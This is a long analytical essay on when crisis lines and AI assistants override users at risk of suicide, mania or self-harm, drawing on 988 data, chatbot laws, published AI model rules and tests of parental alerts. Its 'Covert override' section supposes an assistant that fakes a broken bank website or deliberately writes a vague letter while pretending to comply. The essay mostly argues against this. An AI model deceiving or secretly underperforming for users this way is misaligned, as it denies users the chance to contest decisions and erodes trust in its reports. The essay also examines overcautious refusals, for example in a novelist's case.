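The fourth step is a duty, though the policy calls it a last resort. Counselors must be able to reach a supervisor at all hours, and a supervisor must review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. The checklist in the *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* supplemental guide covers whether the counselor tried every alternative and whether the caller had a psychiatric advance directive. This review can improve the next decision, but it comes too late for the caller who has already had police at the door, and the checklist does not include asking that caller what happened.

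A risk is "imminent" if the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future" unless somebody acts. The user in case A, who plans to die next Friday, might not qualify on Monday. A counselor would probably spend the call making a safety plan (a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact) and offer to follow up before Friday. A company that alerted the police on Monday would therefore act sooner than the country's main crisis line.

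*Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) gives the Lifeline's three reasons for overriding callers. People considering suicide are usually ambivalent, and those who choose to call a suicide prevention service seem especially so. Distress can narrow a person's thinking until they see no alternative to suicide. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may further impair their judgment.

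All three are soft paternalist reasons, and the first is much weaker for an AI assistant. Calling 988 is some evidence that the caller wants to be stopped, but a person who tells a general-purpose assistant about a plan, perhaps halfway through a conversation about something else, hasn't chosen a service meant to prevent suicide.

### How often rescue happens without consent

The Lifeline has long said that fewer than 2 per cent of its calls involve emergency services. The best account of that figure is *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), by the research director of Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the Lifeline. The largest set of figures covers 1,968,317 calls to centers that reported on imminent risk between late 2019 and 2023.

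| Emergency services went out | Calls | Share of all calls | Share of dispatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the caller's agreement | 16,779 | 0.9% | 43% |
| Without it | 16,402 | 0.8% | 42% |
| But did not find the caller | 5,578 | 0.3% | 14% |
| Total | 38,759 | 2.0% | |

Rescue without consent therefore followed about one call in 120, or one in 90 if none of the callers who were never found had agreed to it. The Lifeline's public statement, *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*, puts the share of dispatches with consent at over half. In these figures, that is true only if the callers who were never found are left out.

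A dispatch without consent is much more likely for the callers it is meant for. Such dispatches came to about a quarter of the number of calls that counselors classed as imminent risk. The share of calls that led to a dispatch also varied by center, from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent in a 2007 sample of four. Some centers may have received more desperate callers, but Drapeau thinks that centers also define imminent risk differently, and he notes that the definition doesn't specify how short a "very short time frame" is. He also cautions that centers report their own numbers, some erratically, and that those that chose to report may not be typical.

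Earlier crisis lines, by contrast, intervened too rarely. Researchers who listened in on calls in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress, and the centers sent help to only six. In ten of the 33 cases, counselors did not attempt a rescue. The network therefore wrote rules requiring action, and these failures are a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the person on the phone.

### The case for never overriding a caller

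Trans Lifeline, a crisis line run by and for transgender people, does not send emergency services without the caller's consent and has campaigned for other lines to do the same. Its report, *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who have been through mental health crises.

Leigh and colleagues object that an unwanted rescue can lead to police violence, a forced hospital stay and lasting trauma, and that Black, disabled, poor and LGBTQ people face the greatest danger. They also accuse the Lifeline of misleading callers by advertising itself as confidential without mentioning that a counselor may send the police. They think even the threat of an unwanted rescue does harm, because people who fear it either don't call or don't tell the truth.

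The Lifeline concedes much of this. Its training must teach counselors that police are armed, that encounters with people in crisis sometimes end in death, and that the shame and trauma of an unwanted rescue can deter people from seeking help again. Hospital bills can make things worse for someone whose despair is partly about money. The arrival of police can also reveal to a teenager's family that he is gay before he has told them. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41 per cent worried that contacting 988 would bring the police.

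None of this shows that rescue without consent does more harm than good overall. The people in the Trans Lifeline study don't represent callers in general, and nobody can interview the callers a rescue might have saved. Trans Lifeline's *Safe Hotlines for Crisis Callers* says research has shown that these interventions increase suicidality, but it doesn't name the research. The Allegheny County study gives this claim some support, since it found that detention raised deaths among patients whose cases for detention were borderline, but it doesn't cover people in the middle of an attempt.

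A rule against ever overriding callers is hardest to defend when a caller has attempted suicide and then stops answering. She can no longer consent, and she may have called because she had changed her mind. Drapeau told CBS News, for *Will 988 call the police*, that because of such cases he doubts anyone could abolish involuntary rescue completely.

The complaint about secrecy is easier to accept. A crisis line could tell callers at the start what would make it send someone. Some would hang up or lie, but the others could decide what to say knowing the consequences. An assistant could do this more easily than a counselor, since it can show the rule on screen before a user types anything.

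### What happens when police arrive

Little is known about this. Drapeau's figures don't cover what happens after dispatch, and they don't separate police from paramedics. SAMHSA, the federal agency that funds the Lifeline, has drawn up plans for states to report how many contacts lead to a law enforcement visit.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports that about 98 per cent of 437 users interviewed called the service helpful, and 88 per cent said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. People whom the police had taken from their homes may have been less willing to be interviewed. *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* (Shastri, 2026) reports that, after 988 began, nearly 4,400 fewer teenagers and young adults died by suicide than projected. The conversations, the rescues or something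 unrelated could explain the difference.

*The Washington Post* counted fatal police shootings in the United States for a decade from 2015 and recorded signs of mental illness in about one in five. That count covers every kind of encounter, including armed robberies, so it doesn't show how often a police visit to a suicidal person ends in a shooting. The Lifeline describes the value of a police response in preventing suicide as questionable, and it tells centers to look first for a mobile crisis team, which usually includes a mental health worker. A company whose assistant has users in thousands of towns is unlikely to know which towns have such a team.

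Facebook was the first large technology company to face this problem at scale. In 2017 it began using software to look for signs of suicidal intent in posts and live videos. Employees reviewed what the software found and, in urgent cases, contacted local emergency services. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the program had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. Facebook didn't publish how those people fared or how many had been in danger. It left out the European Union because of privacy law there. Where the program ran, the law allowed Facebook to look for suicidal users but didn't require it to.

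### What the new chatbot laws require

Nearly a dozen US states require operators of "companion" chatbots, which offer something like a continuing relationship, to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. Hanson reports this in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with corporate backers. China also has rules for human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026.

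| Law | What triggers action | What the operator must do | Protection against a mistaken response |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | The user expresses suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service, and have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content | Evidence-based measurement of suicidal thoughts, but no appeal |
| New York's companion law | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address this, and refer the user to a crisis service | No appeal |
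| Connecticut SB 5 | The user expresses suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Respond using "clinical best practices and expertise" | Clinical standards may discourage overreaction |
| China's Interim Measures | The user clearly shows a threat to life or health, such as suicide or self-harm, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss | Intervene, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact | A general complaints procedure, but no check before the contact |

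New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires only a reasonable effort and a referral, and the state's attorney general enforces it. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to publish their protocols and allows anyone injured by a violation to sue.

A referral is only advice, so these two laws mostly don't require an override, which explains why they have few safeguards for users. If the user in case A receives a crisis-line number, or the dialysis patient in case C receives one by mistake, they may find it unwelcome or even insulting, but they lose nothing by receiving it.

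California requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide content. Read literally, this requirement could make a chatbot refuse to write the note for the novelist in case D, since the statute doesn't mention fiction. An operator could reasonably read it as a ban only on encouraging users to harm themselves, but a cautious operator might refuse anyway, and the novelist would have no way to appeal.

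Connecticut's standard concerns how the operator responds to the user. Clinicians don't all agree on best practice, but the crisis lines' preference for the least invasive response would be a sensible place to start. Few if any clinical guidelines would support an operator that called the police over every mention of suicide.

### China's duty to contact someone

The Chinese rules go much further. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated the final text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question-answering and work assistants are exempt unless they do the same. If a user shows extreme mood swings, the service must produce calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in one of the more serious situations in the table, the provider must also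 contact someone.

An earlier draft required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this "striking and logistically complicated" and cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. The final version drops the takeover but keeps the duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact. This spares the user an intrusion, but it also means that no human has to read the conversation before the provider contacts that person. The rules could have required a person to check the conversation without joining it.

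Chinese providers must collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact when users register. Users have to supply this information to get the service, so it differs from the advance consent of Odysseus, who chose to be tied up. A woman whose husband beats her may list him because the form requires a name. The rules require providers to protect users' privacy while identifying dangers, but they don't let users agree to have the contact called in some emergencies and refuse in others.

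People whom a provider has misjudged can complain, and the provider must set a deadline and reply with the outcome. The rules specifically require providers to offer a way to appeal to users wrongly classed as minors. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists fines of up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause actual harm. These fines could apply when an alert causes the harm as well as when a provider fails to send one, though a suicide after a missed alert is far more likely to attract attention.

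The rules also cover case B, at least if the user's assistant is a companion. Most American commitment laws don't cover financial harm, but a Chinese provider that sees a user about to suffer a major loss has to step in and contact someone. An investment isn't a loss until it fails, so a provider would have to decide whether the venture was hopeless or only risky. The duty to contact someone also fits this case poorly, because holding the payment until morning might protect the user without telling anyone about the mania.

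Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. Xin thinks that the American laws let users decide how they relate to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and as members of families and communities. This describes the laws fairly well, but it doesn't show which approach prevents more deaths.

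### The dispute over "evidence-based" detection

California and several other states require operators to use "evidence-based" methods to recognize suicidal thoughts. Hanson argues that the phrase is too vague to follow. She knows of no accurate, scalable and universally validated method for predicting, outside a clinic, whether someone intends to harm themselves. Two candidates, software that analyzes language and short surveys sent throughout the day, both depend on what users choose to reveal, and many people stop answering the surveys.

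She also describes a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately, "but not how or when it would happen." The chatbot treated this as a philosophical remark and offered no crisis resources. Operators who try to catch such hints must analyze conversations closely and keep sensitive records, which can conflict with privacy laws. Washington State, for example, restricts how companies use health information they have inferred about a person.

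Clinicians disagree about how well AI can identify crises. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman finds no evidence that it can do so effectively and would leave the job to professionals. In the same publication, Daniel Barron cites research showing that AI can detect signs of a crisis, though he wants humans to run the service around it.

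Hanson's objection is weaker against California's law than against prediction, because the law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts, and recognizing these in a user's words is easier than predicting an attempt. Operators can also tolerate many false alarms when the only result is a referral. A method accurate enough for showing a phone number may be far too inaccurate for calling a user's family, so "evidence-based" should mean something stricter as the response becomes more intrusive. The Chinese rules, which require the more intrusive response, set no standard of evidence beyond the word "clearly".

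California's wording also leaves out whether the operator's response helps. An operator could detect suicidal thoughts perfectly and still respond in a way that helps nobody. From July 2027 operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. If the number doubles, there could be more users in danger, or the detector could have become better or worse. To find out which, somebody would have to check a sample of the conversations, including ones the detector didn't flag. They would also have to ask some of the referred users whether the referral helped.

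## What current assistants refuse or do within a conversation

The new chatbot laws mostly leave companies to decide how an assistant replies to a user in danger. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a similar document that it calls a constitution. Both companies train their models to follow these documents. If the user in case A writes to ChatGPT, the Model Spec will probably affect the reply more than any statute will.

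Neither document reliably describes what the models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target, usually no more than three months ahead of the models' current behavior. The Spec also covers only the model, not OpenAI's separate monitoring software or rules for users, so readers can't learn from it alone everything that might follow a message about suicide.

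On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI wants the model to be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. These two values can easily conflict when a user wants something dangerous.

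Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice. The detailed rules on self-harm, mania and physical danger described below come from an earlier edition, which OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025.

### Warning the user and then letting them choose

The 2026 edition has a passage on paternalism, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to information they lack or to a chance to think things over. For example, the model can point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made."

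If a distracted man boards the wrong train, GPT may only tell him where it is going. London and Heidari are less strict and would let a friend drag him off. Mill took a view similar to GPT's policy for cases where there is time to warn the person of the danger. Mowshowitz's blunter summary is that the AI should tell people they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

Self-harm is an exception. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and "root" rules rank highest. Neither users nor the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can switch them off. Defaults rank lower, and a user can change them by asking. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule, but the advice on how to talk about mental health is a default. So the user in case A can tell ChatGPT to drop the sympathetic tone, but can't stop it from recommending immediate help if the danger is imminent.

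| Situation | What triggers the rule | What the assistant should do | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Stated intent, or context that strongly suggests a credible risk | Offer support and crisis resources, and urge immediate help if danger is imminent | Encourage or enable self-harm |
| Mania or delusion | Potential signs of either | Acknowledge the feeling and respond safely | Affirm or escalate an ungrounded belief |
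| Physical danger | Enough signal that harm is imminent | Warn the user and suggest precautions | Take over, for instance by calling the police |
| Tasks in the user's accounts | A step that is hard to undo or outside what the user agreed to | Ask first and prefer reversible steps | Go beyond the agreement, even for the user's own good |

OpenAI's trigger for unstated suicide risk combines two questions Monahan and Wexler separated. "Strongly suggests" describes how sure the assistant must be, and "credible" describes how likely the harm must be. OpenAI gives no number for either. Legislatures are just as vague when they write "substantial", but a detained patient can ask a judge to interpret the word.

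OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who has lost a job, can't pay the rent, and asks where to buy an everyday item that could be used for self-harm. In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant expresses concern, offers crisis resources and doesn't name a shop. This overrides the user on fairly thin evidence, since some people who write this are in danger and others are packing to move somewhere cheaper. The refusal barely inconveniences the second group, but it doesn't protect the first group much either, because the item is easy to find. The assistant doesn't ask directly about suicidal thoughts, as a 988 counselor would, though it might well have learned which kind of user it was dealing with by asking.

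### Secrecy, dialysis and the novel

The user in case A also wants nobody to know. OpenAI's self-harm rule doesn't cover requests for secrecy. Another rule forbids the assistant from messaging people in a user's life on its own initiative, so ChatGPT itself should tell no one. But OpenAI monitors conversations and, after human review, may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. If ChatGPT promised secrecy, OpenAI might break that promise. ChatGPT could honestly say that it won't contact anyone itself but that OpenAI might.

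None of the rules in the table depends on capacity. The self-harm rule applies equally to someone who has thought about dying for years and someone who is drunk and heartbroken. In Feinberg's terms, the rule is hard paternalism, though mild, since the assistant only refuses to help.

The lack of any capacity test could cause trouble in case C. The self-harm rule doesn't mention patients who refuse treatment, and an assistant that reacts to the words "I will die" might send the dialysis patient a crisis number instead of a letter. That would be a bad mistake, because the law treats this refusal as the patient's right. Other parts of the Spec support writing the letter. OpenAI wants the assistant to help people without making decisions for them. In one of its examples, a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, and the approved answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you."

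The novelist in case D is an easier case under OpenAI's rules. The assistant should help with creative work and refuse only when a rule requires it. Nothing in the conversation strongly suggests a credible risk, so the self-harm rule doesn't apply.

A user who thinks the assistant has misjudged them can explain themselves in the next message, and a good explanation may change the answer. The Spec's self-harm and mental health sections offer no other recourse, such as a second reader or a written reason. OpenAI also invites objections to the rules. It publishes the Spec, collects comments through feedback forms and has changed the text in response. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in the new edition. Justice Holmes thought people were owed roughly this, along with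 a vote, when a rule affects everybody. Being able to comment on the rules does little for the dialysis patient, who needs a letter this week.

### Rules or judgment

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. It is written primarily for Claude, while OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the rewrite may have increased this difference.

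An unofficial *Glossary* of the constitution's terms defines autonomy as respect for each person's right to make "informed decisions" about their own life. The word "informed" fits soft paternalism, but a soft paternalist would also ask whether the person was competent to decide and did so voluntarily.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is more specific about risk. It says that when a user wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favor their autonomy. Claude should also give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise, and should prefer raising a concern or declining over taking drastic action on its own. Stopping dialysis is legal and endangers only the patient, so Claude should write the letter.

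OpenAI argues for explicit rules, saying that people could not debate where the limits lie if the only instruction were to "be helpful and safe". States publish their grounds for commitment for a similar reason. A user whom Claude refuses may find it harder to point to the sentence that Claude misapplied. But a model with good judgment should do better in cases that no rule covers, and OpenAI's document seems to have no rule for case C.

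Whether Claude's judgment is good enough needs to be tested. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution. The constitution applies only to the main Claude models, and Anthropic has some specialized models that don't fully fit it.

### Ending the chat

OpenAI tells its assistant that in conversations about mental health it should "never change or quit the conversation." In one example, a user thinks they might kill themselves. OpenAI rejects a reply that changes the subject, one that says there is plenty to live for, and one that says only that the assistant isn't a therapist and gives a hotline number. The approved reply acknowledges how the user feels, suggests talking to someone they trust, and then gives the number. By this standard, a "hard stop" that gives a referral and closes the conversation is worse than a bare referral,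 which already fails.

Anthropic lets Claude end some conversations, a feature meant for persistently abusive users, but has instructed it not to do so when a user may be at risk. The threshold for keeping a chat open should be this low, because misjudging the risk only makes an unpleasant conversation a little longer, while a suicidal user may have nobody else to talk to if Claude ends the chat. By contrast, a hospital that sends a suicidal patient home has at least examined her and can telephone the next day.

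An assistant that stays in the conversation can also do harm, because the user might talk to it every night instead of calling a friend. OpenAI has a separate root rule against any relationship with the user that weakens their desire for human company. In one of its examples, a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, and in the approved answer the assistant asks whether they have told those friends how they feel.

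OpenAI also made a plan in October 2026 for chats persistently focused on violence. Ending such a chat early to protect someone else is not an override, but if the user is also at risk, the reasons for continuing the chat apply again.

### How well the models follow these instructions

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, and reports that the update cut the share of unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. We can't tell from a percentage cut how many unsatisfactory answers remained.

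*SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The real gaps could be larger, because the study used each developer's own models as judges, and these may misinterpret a rule in the same way as the model being tested. The figure covers behavior of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often models fail suicidal users. The study also predates the current models.

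OpenAI says its models depart from the Spec because training can lag behind a new edition, can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and cannot cover every situation that users bring. A model would therefore probably handle a plain statement of suicidal intent better than the dialysis patient's letter, because developers have had far more reason to train for such statements.

In plain cases, the remaining problem may be referral rather than detection. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research for *TIME* showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. A more sensitive detector would not help those users, because the chatbot had already detected their distress. The omission is hard to defend, since a referral takes the user a few seconds to read at most.

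However, a company that only wanted to raise its referral rate could add a phone number to every reply that mentions death. The novelist and the dialysis patient would both get one, and so would the suicidal user who had otherwise been given only a disclaimer, an answer OpenAI itself rejects. In the survey of people who turn to chatbots for support, the users most at risk were also the least keen on being handed off, so an abrupt referral may be least welcome to them. They might take it to mean that the assistant wants to get rid of them.

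A better test would use pairs of conversations. For example, a novelist might ask for a suicide note in one, and someone in danger who falsely claims to be writing fiction might ask for the same thing in the other. The tester would count both refusals to help the novelist and failures to refer the person in danger to help. If a developer measures only one of these errors, it can improve its score by making more of the other.

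### When the assistant can move the money

The user in case B wants the assistant to act, and a transfer is much harder to undo than written text is. OpenAI's main safeguard here is an agreed scope, which covers what the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline and asks the user to confirm them.

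The assistant must stay within the scope even when stepping outside it would seem best for the user. In case B, it therefore can't move the savings to an account the user has forgotten about or ring the user's sister. Permission to pay the electricity bill also doesn't cover emptying the account, so an assistant with ordinary access should ask before making this transfer, whether or not it suspects mania.

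OpenAI also wants the assistant to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. In case B, this would mean scheduling the payment for the morning, with a button to cancel it, or sending a small deposit now if the venture will accept one.

In the October 2025 edition, this rule about side effects had root authority. Mowshowitz reports that the new edition makes it a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though the answer he got from a Claude model was that it made no practical difference. The change could matter in case B, because a person in a manic episode is the kind of user who would order the assistant to stop asking and send the money. An assistant that accepted this waiver would be acting much like the staff at Burch's hospital, who took a confused man's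 signature at face value. It would be safer to honor such a waiver only if the user gave it when calmer.

In OpenAI's example of mania, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day, to "connect the final dots." In the approved answer, the assistant remarks on the lack of sleep, suggests rest, and encourages the user to talk to a professional or a loved one, without searching for flights.

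The evidence of mania here is much stronger than fast typing late at night. But a search commits the user to nothing, and a list of fares might show that they can't afford the trip. The assistant also never says that it has decided not to search or what would lead it to do so. The answer OpenAI rejects cheerfully praises the user's energy and lists some flights. Many replies fall between the two, including one that lists the flights, expresses concern about the two nights without sleep, and holds off booking. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many examples in the 2026 edition have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases.

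OpenAI's general principle and its mania example also suggest different endings for case B. Under the principle, GPT should warn the user, check that they mean it, and then respect the answer. If it follows the example, it won't help at all. The most defensible course is probably to begin with the first and keep the second in reserve:

1. Ask the user to confirm the amount, the recipient and any real deadline.
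2. Say openly what is worrying, such as the hour, the hurry and the size of the sum.
3. Offer a version that the user can undo.
4. Make the transfer if the answers are coherent, and otherwise decline and say so.

Declining is a mild restriction, because the user can still log in to the bank and make the payment. For the same reason, it protects the user less than a hold that they can't lift before morning. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step get used to pressing "yes". Users who are asked to confirm every grocery order will be in the habit of ignoring the assistant when it asks about their savings.

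### Covert override

An assistant could also override the user covertly by pretending to obey. It might tell the user in case B that the bank's website is down, or write the dialysis patient a letter so vague that the hospital doesn't understand the request. This is further from due process than anything else an assistant can do within a conversation.

*Vitek* required notice before almost everything else because a person can't contest a decision they don't know about. If the assistant openly refuses to write the dialysis patient's letter, the patient loses a few minutes and asks a nurse. If it deliberately writes a bad letter, the patient believes the hospital knows their wishes and may go through more sessions of unwanted treatment before anyone notices. The patient will probably blame the hospital. A reviewer would also have trouble catching the problem, because the record shows that the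 patient asked for a letter and received one.

Deception has some merit in case B. A manic user who is told that the assistant is worried about their state of mind may get angry and make the payment another way, whereas a story about a broken website might delay them until they have slept. But if the user is actually a sane investor with a midnight deadline, the same story keeps them from explaining their situation and from going directly to the bank. The assistant can also gain time honestly, for example by asking for the recipient's details. And people who know that assistants sometimes fake technical faults for users' own good will have reason to suspect every real fault.

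A covert override works only as long as the user never finds out. It differs from a company waiting until a suicidal user is safe to tell her about an alert, because she finds out and can complain.

OpenAI's rules mostly prohibit the assistant from covertly overriding users. It must not quietly apply higher-ranking instructions in a way that misleads the user. If a business has told it to answer only in metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, it should say that it can't use miles before giving the figure in kilometers. It also may not steer users by concealing relevant facts. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, it is likewise dishonest for Claude to present deliberately watered-down work as its best.

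OpenAI makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models could therefore write a protective rule, mark it confidential, and leave its users unaware of why the assistant keeps changing the subject. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules in ChatGPT but only encourages other businesses to do the same. A sensible limit would let a business hide the wording of a protective rule, but never the fact that the assistant is declining to do something.

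Covert override is hard to detect in a single conversation, so a company has to compare many. It can give the assistant the same task repeatedly, varying only whether the user seems well or unwell, and check whether the quality of its work drops without an explanation.

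## When AI companies alert relatives or the police

Unlike a refusal or a warning, an external alert reaches someone other than the user and the company, and the company can't take it back. OpenAI sends alerts to contacts whom adult users have chosen, to the parents of teenagers and, in some cases, to the police.

### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature for adults. The steps below follow OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help article *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

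Suppose the user in case A, who has a suicide plan and a date, had signed up in the spring and named a brother as the contact. ChatGPT allows only one contact, who must be an adult. The brother would have received an invitation explaining the role, and the feature would have started only if he accepted within a week.

Months later the user tells ChatGPT about next Friday. Monitoring software flags the conversation. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the brother, and suggests ways to start a conversation with him first. A small, specially trained team then reads the exchange, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers decide that the conversation may indicate a serious safety concern, the brother gets a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and that he should check in. The message includes none of the chat.

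Most of these steps have a counterpart in law.

| Step | Legal safeguard it resembles | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The user names a contact | Advance directive | A way to choose what triggers the alert |
| The contact accepts | Telling only someone able to help | A check that the contact is safe to tell |
| Software flags a chat | Legal grounds for acting | Published criteria and error rates |
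| ChatGPT warns the user | Notice | Reasons, and time to answer them |
| Trained staff review the chat | Neutral decision-maker | Independence from the company |
| The contact gets a brief message | Least restrictive alternative | A correction if the alert was wrong |
| The user can remove the contact | Right to revoke consent | A rule for removals during a crisis |

OpenAI's standard for sending a message is low, since it requires only that the conversation "may indicate" a serious concern. That seems right for messaging a friend the user chose. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a 1 per cent chance of death was enough to justify such a message. The same standard would be far too low for calling the police.

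The warning is the most valuable safeguard here. Warning a suicidal user about an alert can be risky, but this user picked the brother and agreed to the arrangement, so it should be less of a shock. The warning also lets the user call him first.

OpenAI lets users remove a contact at any time, but doesn't explain what happens if they do so after the warning and before the reviewers have finished. If removal stops the message, a user can cancel the protection in the situation they set it up for. If it doesn't, "at any time" is misleading. OpenAI could let people choose at sign-up whether a removal takes effect immediately or after a day.

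OpenAI doesn't describe any way for users to tell the reviewers that they think the software has made a mistake. The novelist in case D could type that the suicide note belongs in chapter nine, and a reviewer might see it, but OpenAI doesn't promise to wait for a reply. A mistake about the dialysis patient in case C would be worse, because the patient's contact might receive a message about suicide before the patient had told anyone about stopping treatment. OpenAI admits in the message that its systems can misread a conversation, which lessens the harm of a mistake without correcting it.

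The feature does nothing in case B because it covers suicide, not mania or money. OpenAI also says that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe. The brother may be asleep or on a plane when an alert arrives.

### Few users seem to know about it

Users must switch on ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature themselves, so it helps only those who have heard of it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to the reporter, her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague then opened a new account on her phone, and nothing in the setup mentioned it either. When she asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app.

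OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The new account shows that a person could join ChatGPT without learning that the feature existed, although a few journalists and their acquaintances are not a representative sample of users.

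Inviting users to name a contact during a crisis is a poor substitute for inviting them earlier. The contact has a week to accept, which may be too long, and the user may be in no state to choose well. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally everyone would be offered the option before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups, had heard from people who had lived with suicidal thoughts that they wanted to pick somebody in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

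Other people may never sign up for alerts. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and doubted that a chatbot could persuade them to involve someone else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. An alert could do the most good for someone like her, because nobody else knows. But someone who hides her thoughts from everyone close to her may also be the least likely to name one of them as a contact.

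OpenAI could ask every adult once, at sign-up, to name a contact, and make it as easy to decline as to accept. This would reach far more people than the present arrangement and, unlike the Chinese rules, would not force anyone to name one.

### Alerts to parents

Teenagers have less choice. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts by email, text message or push notification. The alerts first covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders in August 2026 when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Parents don't see the conversations. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has also notified parents since July when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

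Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in September 2025 that the company would contact the authorities if a suicidal teenager was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents. When OpenAI described its alerts again in April 2026, it mentioned only telling parents.

These alerts depend on the presumption in *Parham* that parents act out of affection, which is sometimes false. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a report by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, testers posed as a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and one typed, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." A reviewer who reads that should hesitate before messaging the father, but a system that measures only suicide risk would treat contacting him as more urgent.

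### The alerts that didn't arrive

The same report contains the most detailed public test of these alerts. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four teenagers in crisis. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures.

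None of these accounts produced an alert, but the testers received four alerts in longer tests, where they ran hundreds of prompts through other accounts over several weeks. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand which prompts were serious enough that ChatGPT should offer crisis resources.

| Test | Prompts | Serious prompts | Alerts | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts, up to an hour each | Continuous conversation | Explicit disclosures throughout | 0 | None arrived |
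| One account before the August launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days |
| One account after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour |

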